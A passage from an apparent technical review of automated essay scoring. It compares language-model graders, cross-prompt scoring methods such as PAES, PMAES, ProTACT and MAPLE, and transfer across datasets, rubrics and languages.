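All three models gave one 610-word essay a 3, while the human score was 5. The formula gives it about 3.7, which falls in the band for a 4. Across the test essays, the formula raised QWK to 0.758, about as high as the agreement between two raters. The same procedure without length reached only 0.621, and length without a language model reached 0.688. Because the formula counts length, a school that used it would reward students for writing more.

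### Sensitivity to wording

The same model can grade quite differently under instructions that a person would find equivalent. Corsi and colleagues tested 27 sets of instructions, varying the detail of the rubric, the information given about the usual spread of marks, and whether the model marked directly, marked by criterion, or chose a degree class first. Gemini's typical error (root mean squared error) ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, while GPT-5.4's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. The best instructions differed for each model.

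A fuller rubric does not always make scores more accurate. The universities' full rubrics increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks and had almost no effect on the other two models. Kucia and colleagues found that the full rubric raised Llama 3.1 70B's QWK from 0.533 to 0.601 for holistic scores on ASAP 2.0, but lowered it from 0.321 to 0.235 for trait scores on ELLIPSE. They suggest that long descriptions of six traits interfere with each other when the model is given them all at once.

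Rewording a rubric can also change which models are harshest. In Sunkavalli's study, paraphrasing the Portuguese rubric barely changed the ranking of models by harshness, but paraphrasing the English one changed it considerably. Schools would therefore need to check the exact wording and model they plan to use together.

### When the provider changes the model

A trained network gives the same scores until someone retrains it, but commercial language models change much more often. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score changed in all five. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered ENEM scores by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. A school that made this switch between two exams would see scores fall steeply even if its students wrote just as well. Moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised scores by 125 points.

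These models had different names, so a careful user would know about the switch. But a provider can also change a model without changing its name. According to Gayed, Pack and colleagues (2024) tested four language models on English learners' writing at two points in time and found that the models' scores correlated less with human scores the second time.

Models can also become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, and seven of Rangel and Davalos's 18 open-weight models were no longer on their hosting service by the time the two finished measuring costs. A school can avoid both problems by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model.

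Sunkavalli recommends rescoring a fixed set of essays at regular intervals when using a hosted model. Rescoring 20 essays would have detected each of the four largest shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, a drop of 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, would have required about 100.

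## Scoring essays on a prompt the system has not seen

To measure cross-prompt scoring, researchers usually run a leave-one-prompt-out test on ASAP. They hold out every essay on one prompt, train the system on essays from the other prompts, and have it score the held-out essays. They repeat this for each of the eight prompts and average the QWKs. When they hold out the letters about computers, for example, the system trains only on essays about library censorship, a bicycle trip, airships and the other subjects.

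Researchers convert all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1, as in within-prompt training. Some teams reserve one of the other seven prompts for choosing settings and train on the remaining six.

In this test, the other seven prompts provide more than 11,000 training essays, about ten times as many as a within-prompt network usually gets. Even so, *Conundrums in Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring* (Li and Ng, 2024) lists an average QWK of only 0.474 for Dong's attention network, which reached 0.764 on prompts it had trained on. On the letters about computers, its QWK fell from 0.822 to 0.372. On PERSUADE, Yang, Raković and colleagues found an accuracy gap of 18% to 26% between within-prompt and cross-prompt methods.

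*Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer* (Ridley, He and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the vocabulary problem with two sentences, "I think computers are necessary" and "I believe censorship is useful". They are about equally good, but a network that represents essays by their words gives them very different vectors. Knowledge of the topic also matters. Li and Ng point out that a system may need to know something about Obamacare to judge whether an essay for or against it is persuasive, and it can't learn that from essays on other prompts.

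### Pseudo-labels for the new prompt

In 2018 Jin and colleagues published TDNN, a two-stage system that creates its own training scores for the new prompt. It needs a large batch of essays on that prompt, but nobody has to score them. As Ridley and colleagues describe it, the system works like this:

1. It measures features that don't depend on the topic, such as the numbers of typos and grammar errors, and uses the scored essays on other prompts to learn how these features relate to quality.
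2. It applies what it has learned to the unscored essays on the new prompt, and labels the apparently worst ones 0 and the apparently best ones 1. These are pseudo-labels, because no rater assigned them.
3. It trains a second network, which does use words, on the pseudo-labeled essays. This network then scores all the essays on the new prompt.

The second network can therefore learn which words and examples are typical of strong letters about computers without any human scores for those letters.

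TDNN's published average was 0.686, but Ridley and colleagues got much lower results when they tried to reproduce it. A modified version they built on the same principle averaged 0.658. When they trained it with only 10% of the new prompt's essays, about 180 on most prompts, its average fell to 0.556.

The method also assumes that some essays on the new prompt are very good and others very bad. On prompt 8, where final scores can range from 0 to 60, only two stories got 15 or lower and only one got 60, so a story that TDNN labels 0 may belong a third of the way up the scale. TDNN's published QWK on prompt 8 was 0.574, its lowest on any prompt.

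### Parts of speech in place of words

Ridley and colleagues' system, PAES, replaces each word with its part of speech. Both sentences above become pronoun, verb, noun, verb, adjective, so the network can't tell which is about computers and which is about censorship. The rest of the network is Dong's design. Just before the last step, PAES adds 86 hand-made features to the essay's representation, covering length, readability, sentence complexity, variety of vocabulary and sentiment.

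Their experiments show how much each part contributes:

| What the system gets | Average QWK |
|---|---|
| Words (Dong's network) | 0.435 |
| Parts of speech, in the same network | 0.490 |
| Words and the 86 features | 0.590 |
| The 86 features alone | 0.640 |
| Parts of speech and the 86 features (PAES) | 0.686 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the features. A single layer of weights applied to them beat Dong's full network by about 0.2, and adding the word-based network made the results worse. Adding parts of speech to the features helped, but by less than 0.05.

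PAES scales each feature within each prompt. An essay's word count, for instance, becomes its position between the shortest and longest essays on the same prompt. This makes a 150-word answer about a cyclist comparable with a 650-word story. But PAES can't properly score a single essay without other essays on the new prompt to set the scale.

Later papers usually report an average of 0.658 for PAES instead of 0.686. Li and Ng took the lower figure from a 2023 paper by Chen and Li, who had a competing system.

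Replacing words with parts of speech also removes information a grader needs. If a student submitted the letter about computers for the censorship prompt, the network would get the same sequence of parts of speech and the same counts, which would not show that the letter was off topic. Do, Kim and Lee (2023), in *Prompt- and Trait Relation-aware Cross-prompt Essay Trait Scoring*, make this criticism of systems that leave out everything specific to the prompt.

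### Aligning prompts, and using the prompt's own text

Chen and Li's system, PMAES, uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give some texts similar representations and others different ones. PMAES aims to represent essays on the old and new prompts more consistently, so that what the network learned about quality on the old prompts also applies to the new one. Like TDNN, it trains on unscored essays from the new prompt. Bexte, Ding and Horbach (2025), in *Increasing the Generalizability of Similarity-Based Essay Scoring Through Cross-Prompt Training*, note that it therefore needs additional training for every new prompt.

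Chen and Li reported an average of 0.687 for PMAES. Li and Ng (2026) reran it on ASAP in *ICLE++* and got 0.599. That drop is three times the published gap between PMAES and PAES, so the ranking of these systems is uncertain.

Do and colleagues took a different approach with their system, ProTACT, which also processes the text of the prompt. A new prompt always comes with its text, even if nobody has answered it yet. ProTACT turns the prompt and the essay into vectors and uses attention to connect them. In simplified form, the weight that part i of the prompt gives to part j of the essay is

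α(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j) ÷ √d) ÷ Σ exp(q(i)·k(m) ÷ √d)

where q(i) is a vector for that part of the prompt, k(j) is a vector for that part of the essay, d is the length of the vectors, and the sum runs over all parts of the essay.

ProTACT also has a topic-coherence feature. Topic modeling, a statistical method, groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each essay belongs to each topic. The feature is the largest of these shares, so an essay in the paper with 83% of its content in a single topic has a value of 0.83. Computing the feature requires no human scores.

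Do and colleagues added the parts one at a time and averaged QWK over the holistic and trait scores. Attention to the prompt raised the average from 0.565 to 0.566, and the topic feature then raised it to 0.584. The attention may do so little because ProTACT, like PAES, represents the essay by parts of speech. Only the prompt's vectors contain information about words, so the network can't match "family" in the prompt with "family" in the essay. The topic feature does use the essay's words, but Do and colleagues found that it also helped little without the attention, and that most of the gain came from having both.

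Neither addition fully handles off-topic essays. A letter entirely about computers would score high on topic coherence even if the assignment was about libraries.

The last part of ProTACT is a training penalty for predicting dissimilar scores on two traits when human scores for those traits are strongly correlated. The penalty raised the average to 0.592, but it also makes the network more likely to give a student nearly the same score on every trait.

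On holistic scores alone, ProTACT reached 0.674, compared with 0.670 for the system it was based on. It gained more on individual traits, such as content, where the result rose from 0.551 to 0.596.

### A small network with filtered features

By 2023, the leading systems combined an elaborate network with features that researchers had mostly designed years earlier. To test whether the elaborate network was necessary, Li and Ng dropped it in *Conundrums* and gave the features to a small network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units.

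They began with 111 features from PAES and from Uto and colleagues' scorer, some of which overlap, and added 1,424 of their own. Most of the new ones count common words, pronouns or pairs of neighboring parts of speech. Four use vectors from a language model to measure how close the essay's meaning is to the prompt's, so they compare words with words, which ProTACT's attention does not do.

Discarding weak features was the important step. Li and Ng calculated two correlations between each feature and the human scores in the training essays, one using values and one using ranks. They dropped the feature if the lower correlation fell below a threshold, which they chose using the prompt reserved for choosing settings. Their new features lowered the average from 0.648 to 0.623 without this filter, but raised it from 0.677 to 0.698 when the filter was applied. The 0.698 average is higher than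 PMAES's published result.

The first column of scores in this table is for Dong's network on prompts it had trained on, and the other columns show each system's published results on new prompts.

| Prompt | Dong, familiar prompt | Dong, new prompt | PAES | PMAES | Filtered features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, persuasive | 0.822 | 0.372 | 0.746 | 0.758 | 0.820 |
| 2, persuasive | 0.682 | 0.465 | 0.591 | 0.674 | 0.601 |
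| 3, source-dependent | 0.672 | 0.432 | 0.608 | 0.658 | 0.685 |
| 4, source-dependent | 0.814 | 0.523 | 0.641 | 0.625 | 0.666 |
| 5, source-dependent | 0.803 | 0.586 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.786 |
| 6, source-dependent | 0.811 | 0.574 | 0.609 | 0.578 | 0.682 |
| 7, narrative | 0.801 | 0.514 | 0.707 | 0.749 | 0.693 |
| 8, narrative | 0.705 | 0.323 | 0.635 | 0.718 | 0.654 |
| Average | 0.764 | 0.474 | 0.658 | 0.687 | 0.698 |

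The lead of 0.011 over PMAES is too small to show that Li and Ng's model is better, since they trained it with a single random seed and PMAES was ahead on prompts 2, 7 and 8. But even a tie supports their argument that several years of increasingly complicated networks had added little that well-chosen features couldn't provide.

The average was 0.698, but results ranged from 0.601 on prompt 2 to 0.820 on prompt 1. On prompt 1, which asked for letters about computers, the small network did as well with no scored letters as Dong's network did after training on about a thousand. It fell furthest below Dong's within-prompt results on prompts 4 and 6, by 0.148 and 0.129. Scores on prompt 6 depend on specific facts about airships, which general measurements of writing can't detect. A school can't assume that the network will score its own new prompt as accurately as it scored prompt 1.

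Most of the features with the highest correlations, such as the number of different words and the number of syllables, tend to rise with essay length. The small network's success may therefore depend on longer essays earning higher scores on the new prompt too.

Large language models that score from a rubric alone also work without scored essays on the prompt. In Shibata and Miyamura's tests on ASAP, GPT-4o stayed below the small network's 0.698 even when it compared pairs of essays.

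### True trait scores and predicted ones

Li and Ng tested how well a program could predict an essay's holistic score from human scores for traits such as organization and development. They gave a simple linear formula the trait scores for each ASAP essay, but not the essay itself. *Conundrums* reports a QWK of 0.88 and describes the experiment as a leave-one-prompt-out test. However, *ICLE++* reports 0.880 for within-prompt scoring and 0.835 for new prompts, so the 0.88 in *Conundrums* probably comes from within-prompt scoring. Both 0.880 and 0.835 are far above 0.698.

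In practice, a program has to predict the trait scores first. When Li and Ng replaced the human trait scores with predicted ones, the average fell to between 0.518 and 0.554, depending on the features used for the predictions. The second step had been trained on accurate trait scores and relied on them completely, but the predicted scores were inaccurate. Adding the essay's features to the second step raised the average to about 0.68, slightly below the 0.698 Li and Ng had reached without traits. Predicting the traits and the holistic score together in one network also gave a lower average than using no traits, 0.662 at best.

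Li and Ng's trait predictions were poor enough to explain this, with a best QWK of 0.592 for content and 0.439 for conventions. Better predictions might help, but a result based on human trait scores is an upper limit and not a practical method, because a person who scores an essay's traits could also give it a holistic score.

The one exception is the *ICLE++* rerun, in which PMAES did slightly better on ASAP with traits (0.610) than without them (0.599).

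### Mixed genres and rubrics

In *ICLE++*, Li and Ng also call the design of the test "rather strange" because it mixes ASAP's genres and rubrics. A system that scores the stories on prompt 8 has trained on one other set of stories and on thousands of essays of other kinds. Li and Ng doubt that a system trained on one kind of writing can reasonably be expected to score another. A low QWK on prompt 8 might be due to the change of genre or rubric rather than the new topic.

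PERSUADE allows a fairer test because all its essays are argumentative and have scores from 1 to 6. Bexte and colleagues trained a separate scorer on each of its 15 prompts and tested it on the others, then did the same with ASAP's eight prompts. On the prompts that the scorers had trained on, the average QWK was similar, at 0.75 for PERSUADE and 0.77 for ASAP. On new prompts, it was 0.60 for PERSUADE and 0.44 for ASAP. Changing the prompt therefore lowered QWK much less where the genre and scale stayed the same.

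The kind of task mattered most for scorers trained on prompts without a source text. They averaged 0.77 on the same prompt, 0.69 on other prompts of that kind, and 0.53 on prompts with a source text, so a new topic lowered the average by 0.08 and a new kind of task lowered it by another 0.16. Scorers trained on prompts with a source text did about equally badly on new prompts of either kind, at 0.58 and 0.56. Learning to score answers about one source text may not help much with another because each text is different.

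Gayed's fine-tuned language model also performed consistently within a single genre, with QWKs from 0.677 to 0.730 on eight TOEFL prompts it had not trained on.

A single genre doesn't guarantee good results, though. ICLE++ has 1,006 persuasive essays on ten prompts, all scored with one rubric, and PMAES reached only 0.251 on its new prompts. But two networks trained on the prompts they were tested on reached only 0.399 and 0.307, so most of the difficulty must come from something other than the change of prompt. The collection has only about 100 essays per prompt, and nearly all of them are about the same length.

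### Pairing essays from different prompts

Bexte and colleagues also tested a training method meant to stop a scorer from relying on topic words. Their network takes two essays and predicts the difference between their scores. To score a new essay, it compares the essay with one that already has a human score:

new score = reference essay's score + predicted difference

If the reference essay has a score of 4 and the predicted difference is −1, the new essay gets a 3. The system repeats this with 25 reference essays and averages the results.

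Researchers usually train such a network on pairs of essays on the same prompt. Bexte and colleagues instead paired only essays on different prompts. If one essay is about a supposed face on Mars and the other is about cell phones at school, the words "Mars" and "phone" don't help determine which is better. The network has to use qualities that both essays can have, such as a varied vocabulary or clear transitions.

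One experiment compared training on pairs of essays from the same prompt with training on pairs from different prompts. It increased the number of prompts in the training data while keeping the total number of essays the same. With same-prompt pairs, QWK on new prompts tended to fall as the number of prompts grew. With different-prompt pairs, it stayed level or rose. In the most extreme case, using different-prompt pairs raised QWK from 0.26 to 0.55. The gain came from the pairing and was largest with many prompts, so adding prompts is not enough by itself.

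One likely reason is that same-prompt training never requires the network to compare essays on different topics. The network must make such comparisons to score an essay on a new prompt, because all its reference essays are on other topics.

The new pairing also improved scores on familiar prompts. Bexte and colleagues trained each network for only 5 epochs, compared with 80 for the system they adapted, and expect longer training to improve the results further.

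### Newer methods

MOOSE, from 2025, divides the judgment among three parts of a network, called experts. One assesses the essay's overall quality, one compares it with other essays, and one assesses its relevance to the prompt. MOOSE's published average over the ASAP traits was 0.640, but Albatarni, Bashendy and colleagues (2026) found in *MAPLE* that the released code used the test essays to choose the best version of the model, which inflates the result. They got 0.635 with the same procedure and 0.538 when they used separate essays for the choice. The average for ProTACT, published two years before MOOSE, works out at 0.575 over the same eight traits.

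*Towards Prompt Generalization* (2025) gives the network each essay along with a copy that has its errors corrected, so it can compare "benifet" with "benefit". Such errors have little to do with the topic, so they should be useful on any prompt. Scoring improved for conventions and sentence fluency, as expected, and also for content and narrativity, which is harder to explain.

*TRATES* (Eltanbouly, Albatarni and Elsayed, 2025) uses a large language model to turn each trait's rubric into questions and answer them for every essay. A simple regression model then combines the answers with general features of the writing to predict the trait score. The language model never has to choose a number on the scale, a step many language models get wrong.

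MAPLE changes how the network practices. Ordinary training mixes essays from all the old prompts, while MAPLE gives the network 30,000 small exercises that each imitate the real task. In an exercise, the network gets a few essays with each score from one or more prompts, and has to score essays from a different prompt. For each score level l, it averages the representations of the k example essays with that score:

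c(l) = (1 ÷ k) Σ f(x)

where f(x) is the representation of essay x. The result, c(l), is called a prototype. A new essay gets the score of the nearest prototype, and training adjusts the network so that this is more often the right one. The network also uses the prompt, the rubric and hand-made features.

Albatarni and colleagues trained on 40 ELLIPSE prompts at a time and tested on four others. MAPLE averaged 0.615 over six traits, compared with 0.530 for TRATES. On LAILA, the Arabic collection, MAPLE scored 0.619 and the next-best system scored 0.597.

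MAPLE averaged 0.560 on ASAP, below the 0.610 of another 2025 system, because of how prompt 8 is scored. Prompt 8 has 11 score levels for its traits, and no other prompt has more than six. When prompt 8 is the unseen prompt, MAPLE has no examples for five of the levels, so it can never assign those scores. This supports Li and Ng's objection to the test. MAPLE beat the other systems on the three traits scored on the same scale in every prompt that uses them.

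### Learning from the essays to be scored

A teacher grading a new assignment has the students' essays but no scores for them yet. Transductive learning trains a system partly on the essays it is about to score. Li and Ng (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits*, apply it to cross-prompt scoring and present it as practical for classrooms because it needs no additional human scores. TDNN and PMAES had already trained on unscored essays from the new prompt, although Li and Ng describe their work as the first such application.

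Batch size could be a problem in a classroom. The modified TDNN's performance fell by about 0.1 when the batch shrank to about 180 essays, and a single class may have only 30.

### Scoring a few essays by hand

The alternative is to have someone score a few essays on the new prompt. In *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a BERT-based network with 32 scored essays from a prompt and used another 32 to choose settings, so each prompt required 64 human-scored essays. The average QWK over the holistic and trait scores was 0.593. Three additions raised it to 0.639, while the same basic network reached 0.701 after training on about 1,000 essays.

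Most of the improvement came from a correction that Choi and colleagues call score alignment. Networks tend to avoid the ends of the scale, especially after little training. The correction compares predicted and human scores for the weakest and strongest of the 32 essays set aside for settings, and uses the differences to decide where the lowest and highest predictions should be. It then stretches all the predictions to fit:

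aligned score = a + (b − a) × (prediction − lowest prediction) ÷ (highest prediction − lowest prediction)

Here a and b are the new lowest and highest scores. Suppose the predictions run from 0.2 to 0.8, with the weakest essays scored 0.1 too high and the strongest 0.1 too low. Then a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, and a prediction of 0.7 becomes about 0.77. This step alone raised the average from 0.593 to 0.630.

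Choi and colleagues also add a more careful form of pseudo-labeling. The network scores each unscored essay ten times with random parts of the network switched off. If the ten scores are close together, the prediction is probably reliable. They divide the essays into eight groups by predicted score and take the 32 with the most consistent scores from each, which gives 256 extra training essays. These cover the whole range of predicted scores, not just the extremes that TDNN used.

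The third addition, a second round of training with LoRA adapters, made little difference with so few essays.

Hand-scoring 64 essays may improve a school's holistic scores less than these averages suggest. Choi and colleagues' full method reached 0.686, about the same as the 0.698 that Li and Ng's small network reached with no scored essays on the prompt, though the two tests differ in their details. The hand-scored essays seem more useful for trait scores, which cross-prompt systems predict poorly.

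The 64 essays were also easier to learn from than a teacher's first 64 would be. Choi and colleagues chose them to cover the score range evenly, which they could do because ASAP already has a human score for every essay. A teacher would have to score many more than 64 to find enough very weak and very strong essays.

Choi and colleagues also tested training the network on other prompts' essays at the same time as the target prompt's. This helped when there were 16 or 32 scored essays per prompt. Above 64, the network did better when trained on the target prompt's essays alone. At 128, including the other seven prompts lowered the average QWK by about 0.04.

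## Moving to another collection, rubric or language

A leave-one-prompt-out test uses essays on a prompt left out of training, but the training and test essays still come from the same collection. When a school buys a trained scorer, the prompts, students, rubric and raters may all differ from those in the training collection.

### What changes besides the prompt

Suppose a scorer trained on the letters about computers has to score letters from the First Certificate in English (FCE), a Cambridge exam for upper-intermediate learners. The genre and length are about the same. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) lists the exam's first task as a letter of 200 to 400 words. But the writers are learners of English, the rubric and raters differ, and the scale runs from 0 to 40 instead of 1 to 6.

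Changing the writers, the rubric or the raters causes different kinds of error. With new writers, features such as grammar mistakes may become more or less useful for telling strong essays from weak ones. A new rubric changes the correct score, so a scorer can measure an essay as well as before and still be wrong. New raters may be harsher. Each Austrian school-leaving essay in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* had one grader, so a program that matches the grade also matches that person's habits. The file format can also matter. Those essays came as PDFs that software had to convert back into text, and some of the conversion errors were counted as the students' writing mistakes.

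A drop in QWK between two collections can have many causes. Kucia and colleagues, for example, got a much higher QWK from Llama 3.1 70B on ASAP 2.0 than on ELLIPSE, but the two collections differed in their writers, rubric, scale and kind of score.

*Is One Dataset Enough for Evaluation?* (Eltanbouly, Sayed and Elsayed, 2026) tests most directly whether results carry over to other collections. It ran eight cross-prompt models on three collections, first training and testing within each collection, then testing on collections the models had not trained on. Performance was significantly inconsistent, and the paper concluded that one collection is not enough to build or judge a robust scorer. This supports Li and Ng's concern about ASAP. *S-GRADES* (2026) found similar gaps for three large language models on essay and short-answer collections, in tests that included prompts with scored examples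 from a different collection.

The ranking of two systems can change from one collection to another. On ASAP's traits, ProTACT was ahead of MOOSE once researchers stopped using the test essays to choose MOOSE's best version. On holistic scores in LAILA, the Arabic collection, MOOSE was ahead by 0.649 to 0.578. The comparison is rough because one result is for traits and the other for holistic scores, and the version of MOOSE tested on LAILA may also have been chosen using the test essays.

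### How a new scale lowers QWK

If a trained scorer gives a letter 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, that score converts to 3 on a scale from 1 to 6 and to 16 on a scale from 0 to 40. The conversion is accurate only if two-fifths of the way up the scale means the same quality on both tests. If FCE raters would give the letter a 24, the converted score is 8 points too low. The scores for most other letters may also be too low, even if the scorer ranks them all correctly.

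QWK penalizes this heavily. The formula given earlier can be rewritten as

QWK = 2 × r × s(h) × s(m) ÷ (s(h)² + s(m)² + d²)

where r is the correlation between human and machine scores, s(h) and s(m) are their standard deviations, and d is the difference between their averages. Suppose the correlation is 0.80 throughout and the human scores have a standard deviation of 1:

| Machine scores | Correlation | QWK |
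|---|---|---|
| Same average and spread as the human scores | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Half the spread | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Average one standard deviation too low | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Both problems | 0.80 | 0.36 |

The scorer in the last row ranks essays as well as the one in the first row. A school could fix most of the last-row scorer's errors by scoring some essays by hand and adjusting the average and spread of the machine scores to match. A scorer with a QWK of 0.36 because it doesn't separate good essays from bad ones would need much more than this adjustment. A study of transfer should therefore report the correlation and the average difference between machine and human scores along with QWK.

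In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) used real and artificial scores to show that QWK can also be unstable or misleading, depending on the number of essays, the score range and how unevenly the scores are spread. They recommend variants of Gwet's AC2, another measure of agreement.

Results from the same essays may not be comparable either. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* lists FCE scores from 0 to 40 for the first two tasks and from 0 to 5 for the others, while the next study converts each FCE response's grade to a scale from 0 to 20.

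### Between two English tests

BERT and similar models were trained mostly on books and Wikipedia, which contain few learners' mistakes. A model would plausibly score learners better, and move more easily from one English test to another, if it were first trained on a lot of learner writing. *Does Continued Pretraining on a Learner Corpus Improve Automated Essay Scoring* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this with EFCAMDAT, a collection of about 45 million words by learners from 198 nationalities. The extra training needs no scores, because the model learns by filling in the 15% of words or word pieces hidden in each text.

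Nguyen did this with BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and compared each with its ordinary version. To test transfer, he fine-tuned each model on one exam and then on 50, 100 or 200 scored essays from the other. The exams were the FCE and IELTS, an English test with scores from 0 to 9. These are the QWKs for BERT:

| Move | Model | Trained on the target exam only | Moved, 50 essays | Moved, 100 essays | Moved, 200 essays |
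|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IELTS to FCE | Ordinary BERT | 0.571 | 0.417 | 0.514 | 0.586 |
| IELTS to FCE | With learner writing | 0.598 | 0.429 | 0.483 | 0.510 |
| FCE to IELTS | Ordinary BERT | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.733 | 0.808 |
| FCE to IELTS | With learner writing | 0.689 | 0.375 | 0.628 | 0.660 |

The learner writing did not reliably help. Across the three models, it lowered QWK in all nine comparisons for transfer to IELTS and raised it in five of nine for transfer to the FCE. The effects on single exams were also mixed. BERT improved on the FCE, while RoBERTa's QWK fell from 0.661 to 0.489 on IELTS.

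Ordinary BERT transferred surprisingly well from FCE to IELTS essays. After training on FCE responses and only 50 IELTS essays, it performed as well as it had after training on about 500 IELTS essays alone. Transfer from IELTS to FCE worked less well, possibly because the IELTS set is much smaller than the FCE set, which has roughly 1,700 scored responses.

The 0.375 in the last row is a real example of the scale problem. Compared with training on IELTS alone, QWK fell by 0.314, but the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the essays, fell only from 0.764 to 0.699. The model still ranked the essays fairly well and probably bunched its scores too closely together. With 200 essays from the new exam, it recovered most of the lost QWK.

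Nguyen attributes the poor results to EFCAMDAT's learner writing being too different from IELTS essays. Beginners wrote most of it, and its common words include "I'm", "my" and "like", whereas IELTS essays often use "society", "countries" and "however". A main clause with its dependent clauses averages 9 words in the most elementary EFCAMDAT texts, 16 in the most advanced and 21 in IELTS essays.

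To check, Nguyen repeated the extra training with only elementary, intermediate or advanced texts. Intermediate texts, the closest match to the FCE, raised BERT's QWK on that exam to 0.609. But ordinary BERT had a higher QWK than all three versions after a move between exams, in both directions and with any number of essays. Nguyen's own measure makes the extra training look better because it compares each model with its own result on a single exam, which the extra training had sometimes already lowered.

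These results come from one random seed and about 107 IELTS test essays, so small differences mean little. The results still suggest that a school with 200 scored essays from its own test should fine-tune on them before looking for more learner writing.

### Rubrics that were not in the training data

A teacher may also keep the assignment and change the criteria. After grading the letters about computers for overall quality, the teacher might want to know whether each student answered the critics who worry about exercise and family time, but the old scores provide little information about that.

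In *When Rubrics Change*, Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could score essays on rubrics it hadn't been trained on. They used 500 PERSUADE essays that people had scored from 0 to 4 on six critical-thinking rubrics: combining sources, evaluating evidence, using counterarguments, relying on facts over opinions, drawing conclusions and avoiding logical fallacies. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on four rubrics and tested it on the other two, repeating this until each rubric had been left out of training once. The model always received the text of the new rubric. The test used 100 essays.

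In the hardest version, the model was tested on rubrics and essays that were not in its training data. The researchers added six general traits to the training, such as how clearly an essay states its claim and how well it connects evidence to that claim. GPT-4.1 rated each training essay on these traits at one of three levels, and Llama learned to predict the ratings along with the rubric score. The traits were meant to teach Llama to recognize claims and evidence, which could then help it score essays under a new rubric.

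Their main measure was macro F1. For each score level, F1 combines precision (the share of essays the model placed at that level that belong there) and recall (the share of essays belonging at that level that the model placed there).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each level, so a rare score counts as much as a common one. A model that sticks to a few common scores therefore gets a low macro F1. Fine-tuning only slightly increased how often Llama gave the exact score, from 37.2% to 39.9%, but it raised macro F1 from 0.222 to 0.353.

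| Scorer | Exact agreement | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, new essays and rubrics | 39.9% | 0.353 |
| The same, also predicting traits | 43.6% | 0.403 |
| Llama, with human scores for the test essays on the four old rubrics | 47.0% | 0.431 |
| GPT-5-mini, zero-shot | 49.2% | 0.410 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 53.2% | 0.450 |

Predicting the traits raised macro F1 by 5.0 percentage points, but this was the best of four ways of using them, and two of the others lowered it. When the model also had to write an explanation for each trait, macro F1 dropped to 0.329. Nobody checked GPT-4.1's trait ratings against human ones.

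The six traits may also be closer to the "unseen" rubrics than that label implies. One trait is how much an essay considers other viewpoints, which is most of what the counterargument rubric measures. These traits would be of little help in scoring essays on a new rubric for humor or spelling.

Kumar and colleagues emphasize that their best model came within 1.9 points of GPT-5, but that was in the easier version, where people had already scored the same test essays on the four other rubrics. The gap was 4.7 points in the hardest version, which is closer to what a school faces with a new rubric and a new class. GPT-5 needed no scored essays. On this evidence, a teacher who often changes rubrics would do better with a large language model than with a small fine-tuned one, but even GPT-5 missed the exact score almost half the time.

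### French certification essays

For a new language, researchers usually train a new scorer instead of reusing an English one. They then have to test whether the same methods work as well as they do in English.

Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, trained eight scorers on 27,683 essays from the TCF, a test of French whose uses include citizenship applications and immigration to Canada. The exam places candidates at one of six levels, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). One scorer used only CamemBERT, a French language model similar to BERT. The other seven combined CamemBERT in different ways with measurements of the writing, such as the number of errors and the variety of words.

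The eight designs all had QWKs of 0.88 or 0.89 against the reference level. The best one gave the exact level 60% of the time and was within one level 99% of the time. Single raters did slightly better, at 0.91, but their scores had helped to set the reference. An essay's reference was usually the candidate's overall level, provided at least one of the essay's two raters had also chosen that level. The raters' QWK with each other was only 0.83.

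A second set of 961 essays made the comparison fairer because between 9 and 55 raters scored each essay, so no single rater had much influence on the reference score. The models' scores agreed with the reference scores better than on the first set, while single raters' scores agreed with them less well. The models equaled or beat single raters on this set. Much of the models' gain probably comes from the reference scores, since averaging so many raters removes most of their random error.

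This is good evidence that the scorers hadn't just learned the quirks of pairs of raters. It is weaker evidence of how they would do on another test, because both sets come from the same exam. The essays in the first set were somewhat easier to score than those in real use, since the researchers removed essays on which the two raters disagreed and neither had chosen the candidate's overall level. They also split the essays at random rather than by prompt, so most test essays answered a prompt that was in the training data. But with only about 32 essays on each of the 852 prompts, the models can't have learned much about any one topic.

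The best scorer on the first set underrated the strongest writers, putting about 56% of the C2 essays at C1 and only 40% at the correct level. Wilkens and colleagues suggest that measurements such as sentence complexity separate advanced writers poorly. CamemBERT alone showed no such decline at C2, so a testing body that cares most about the top level might prefer it despite its slightly lower overall accuracy.

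### Arabic essays and a controlled comparison

Arabic essays in LAILA have a holistic score from 0 to 32, the sum of seven trait scores. On new prompts, the best published results came from two standard statistical models with hand-made features, at 0.682 and 0.679. Fanar, a large language model shown a few scored examples, reached 0.669, and AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, reached 0.620. Li and Ng had found something similar on ASAP: a small network with well-chosen features did as well as more elaborate systems.

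In *Factors Influence Cross-Prompt Scoring of Arabic Essays*, Suleiman and Goweder (2026) report that a network that scored all the traits together reached 0.637, while a simpler one reached 0.556. They noticed that the two networks also differed in how they split words and divided essays into segments, so the gap may not be due to complexity.

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number, which the model uses to look up a vector. How the tokenizer splits words matters a great deal in Arabic, which attaches words such as "and" and "the" to the word that follows. One version of AraBERT requires software to separate the attached words first, and another takes the text as it is. In their early runs, Suleiman and Goweder accidentally combined the first version's tokenizer with the second version's network.

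They kept this mismatch as a third condition and reran everything with the same segments and three random seeds. For comparison, they built a simple linear model with 19 features, such as word count, sentence length and the shares of different parts of speech. It reached 0.621.

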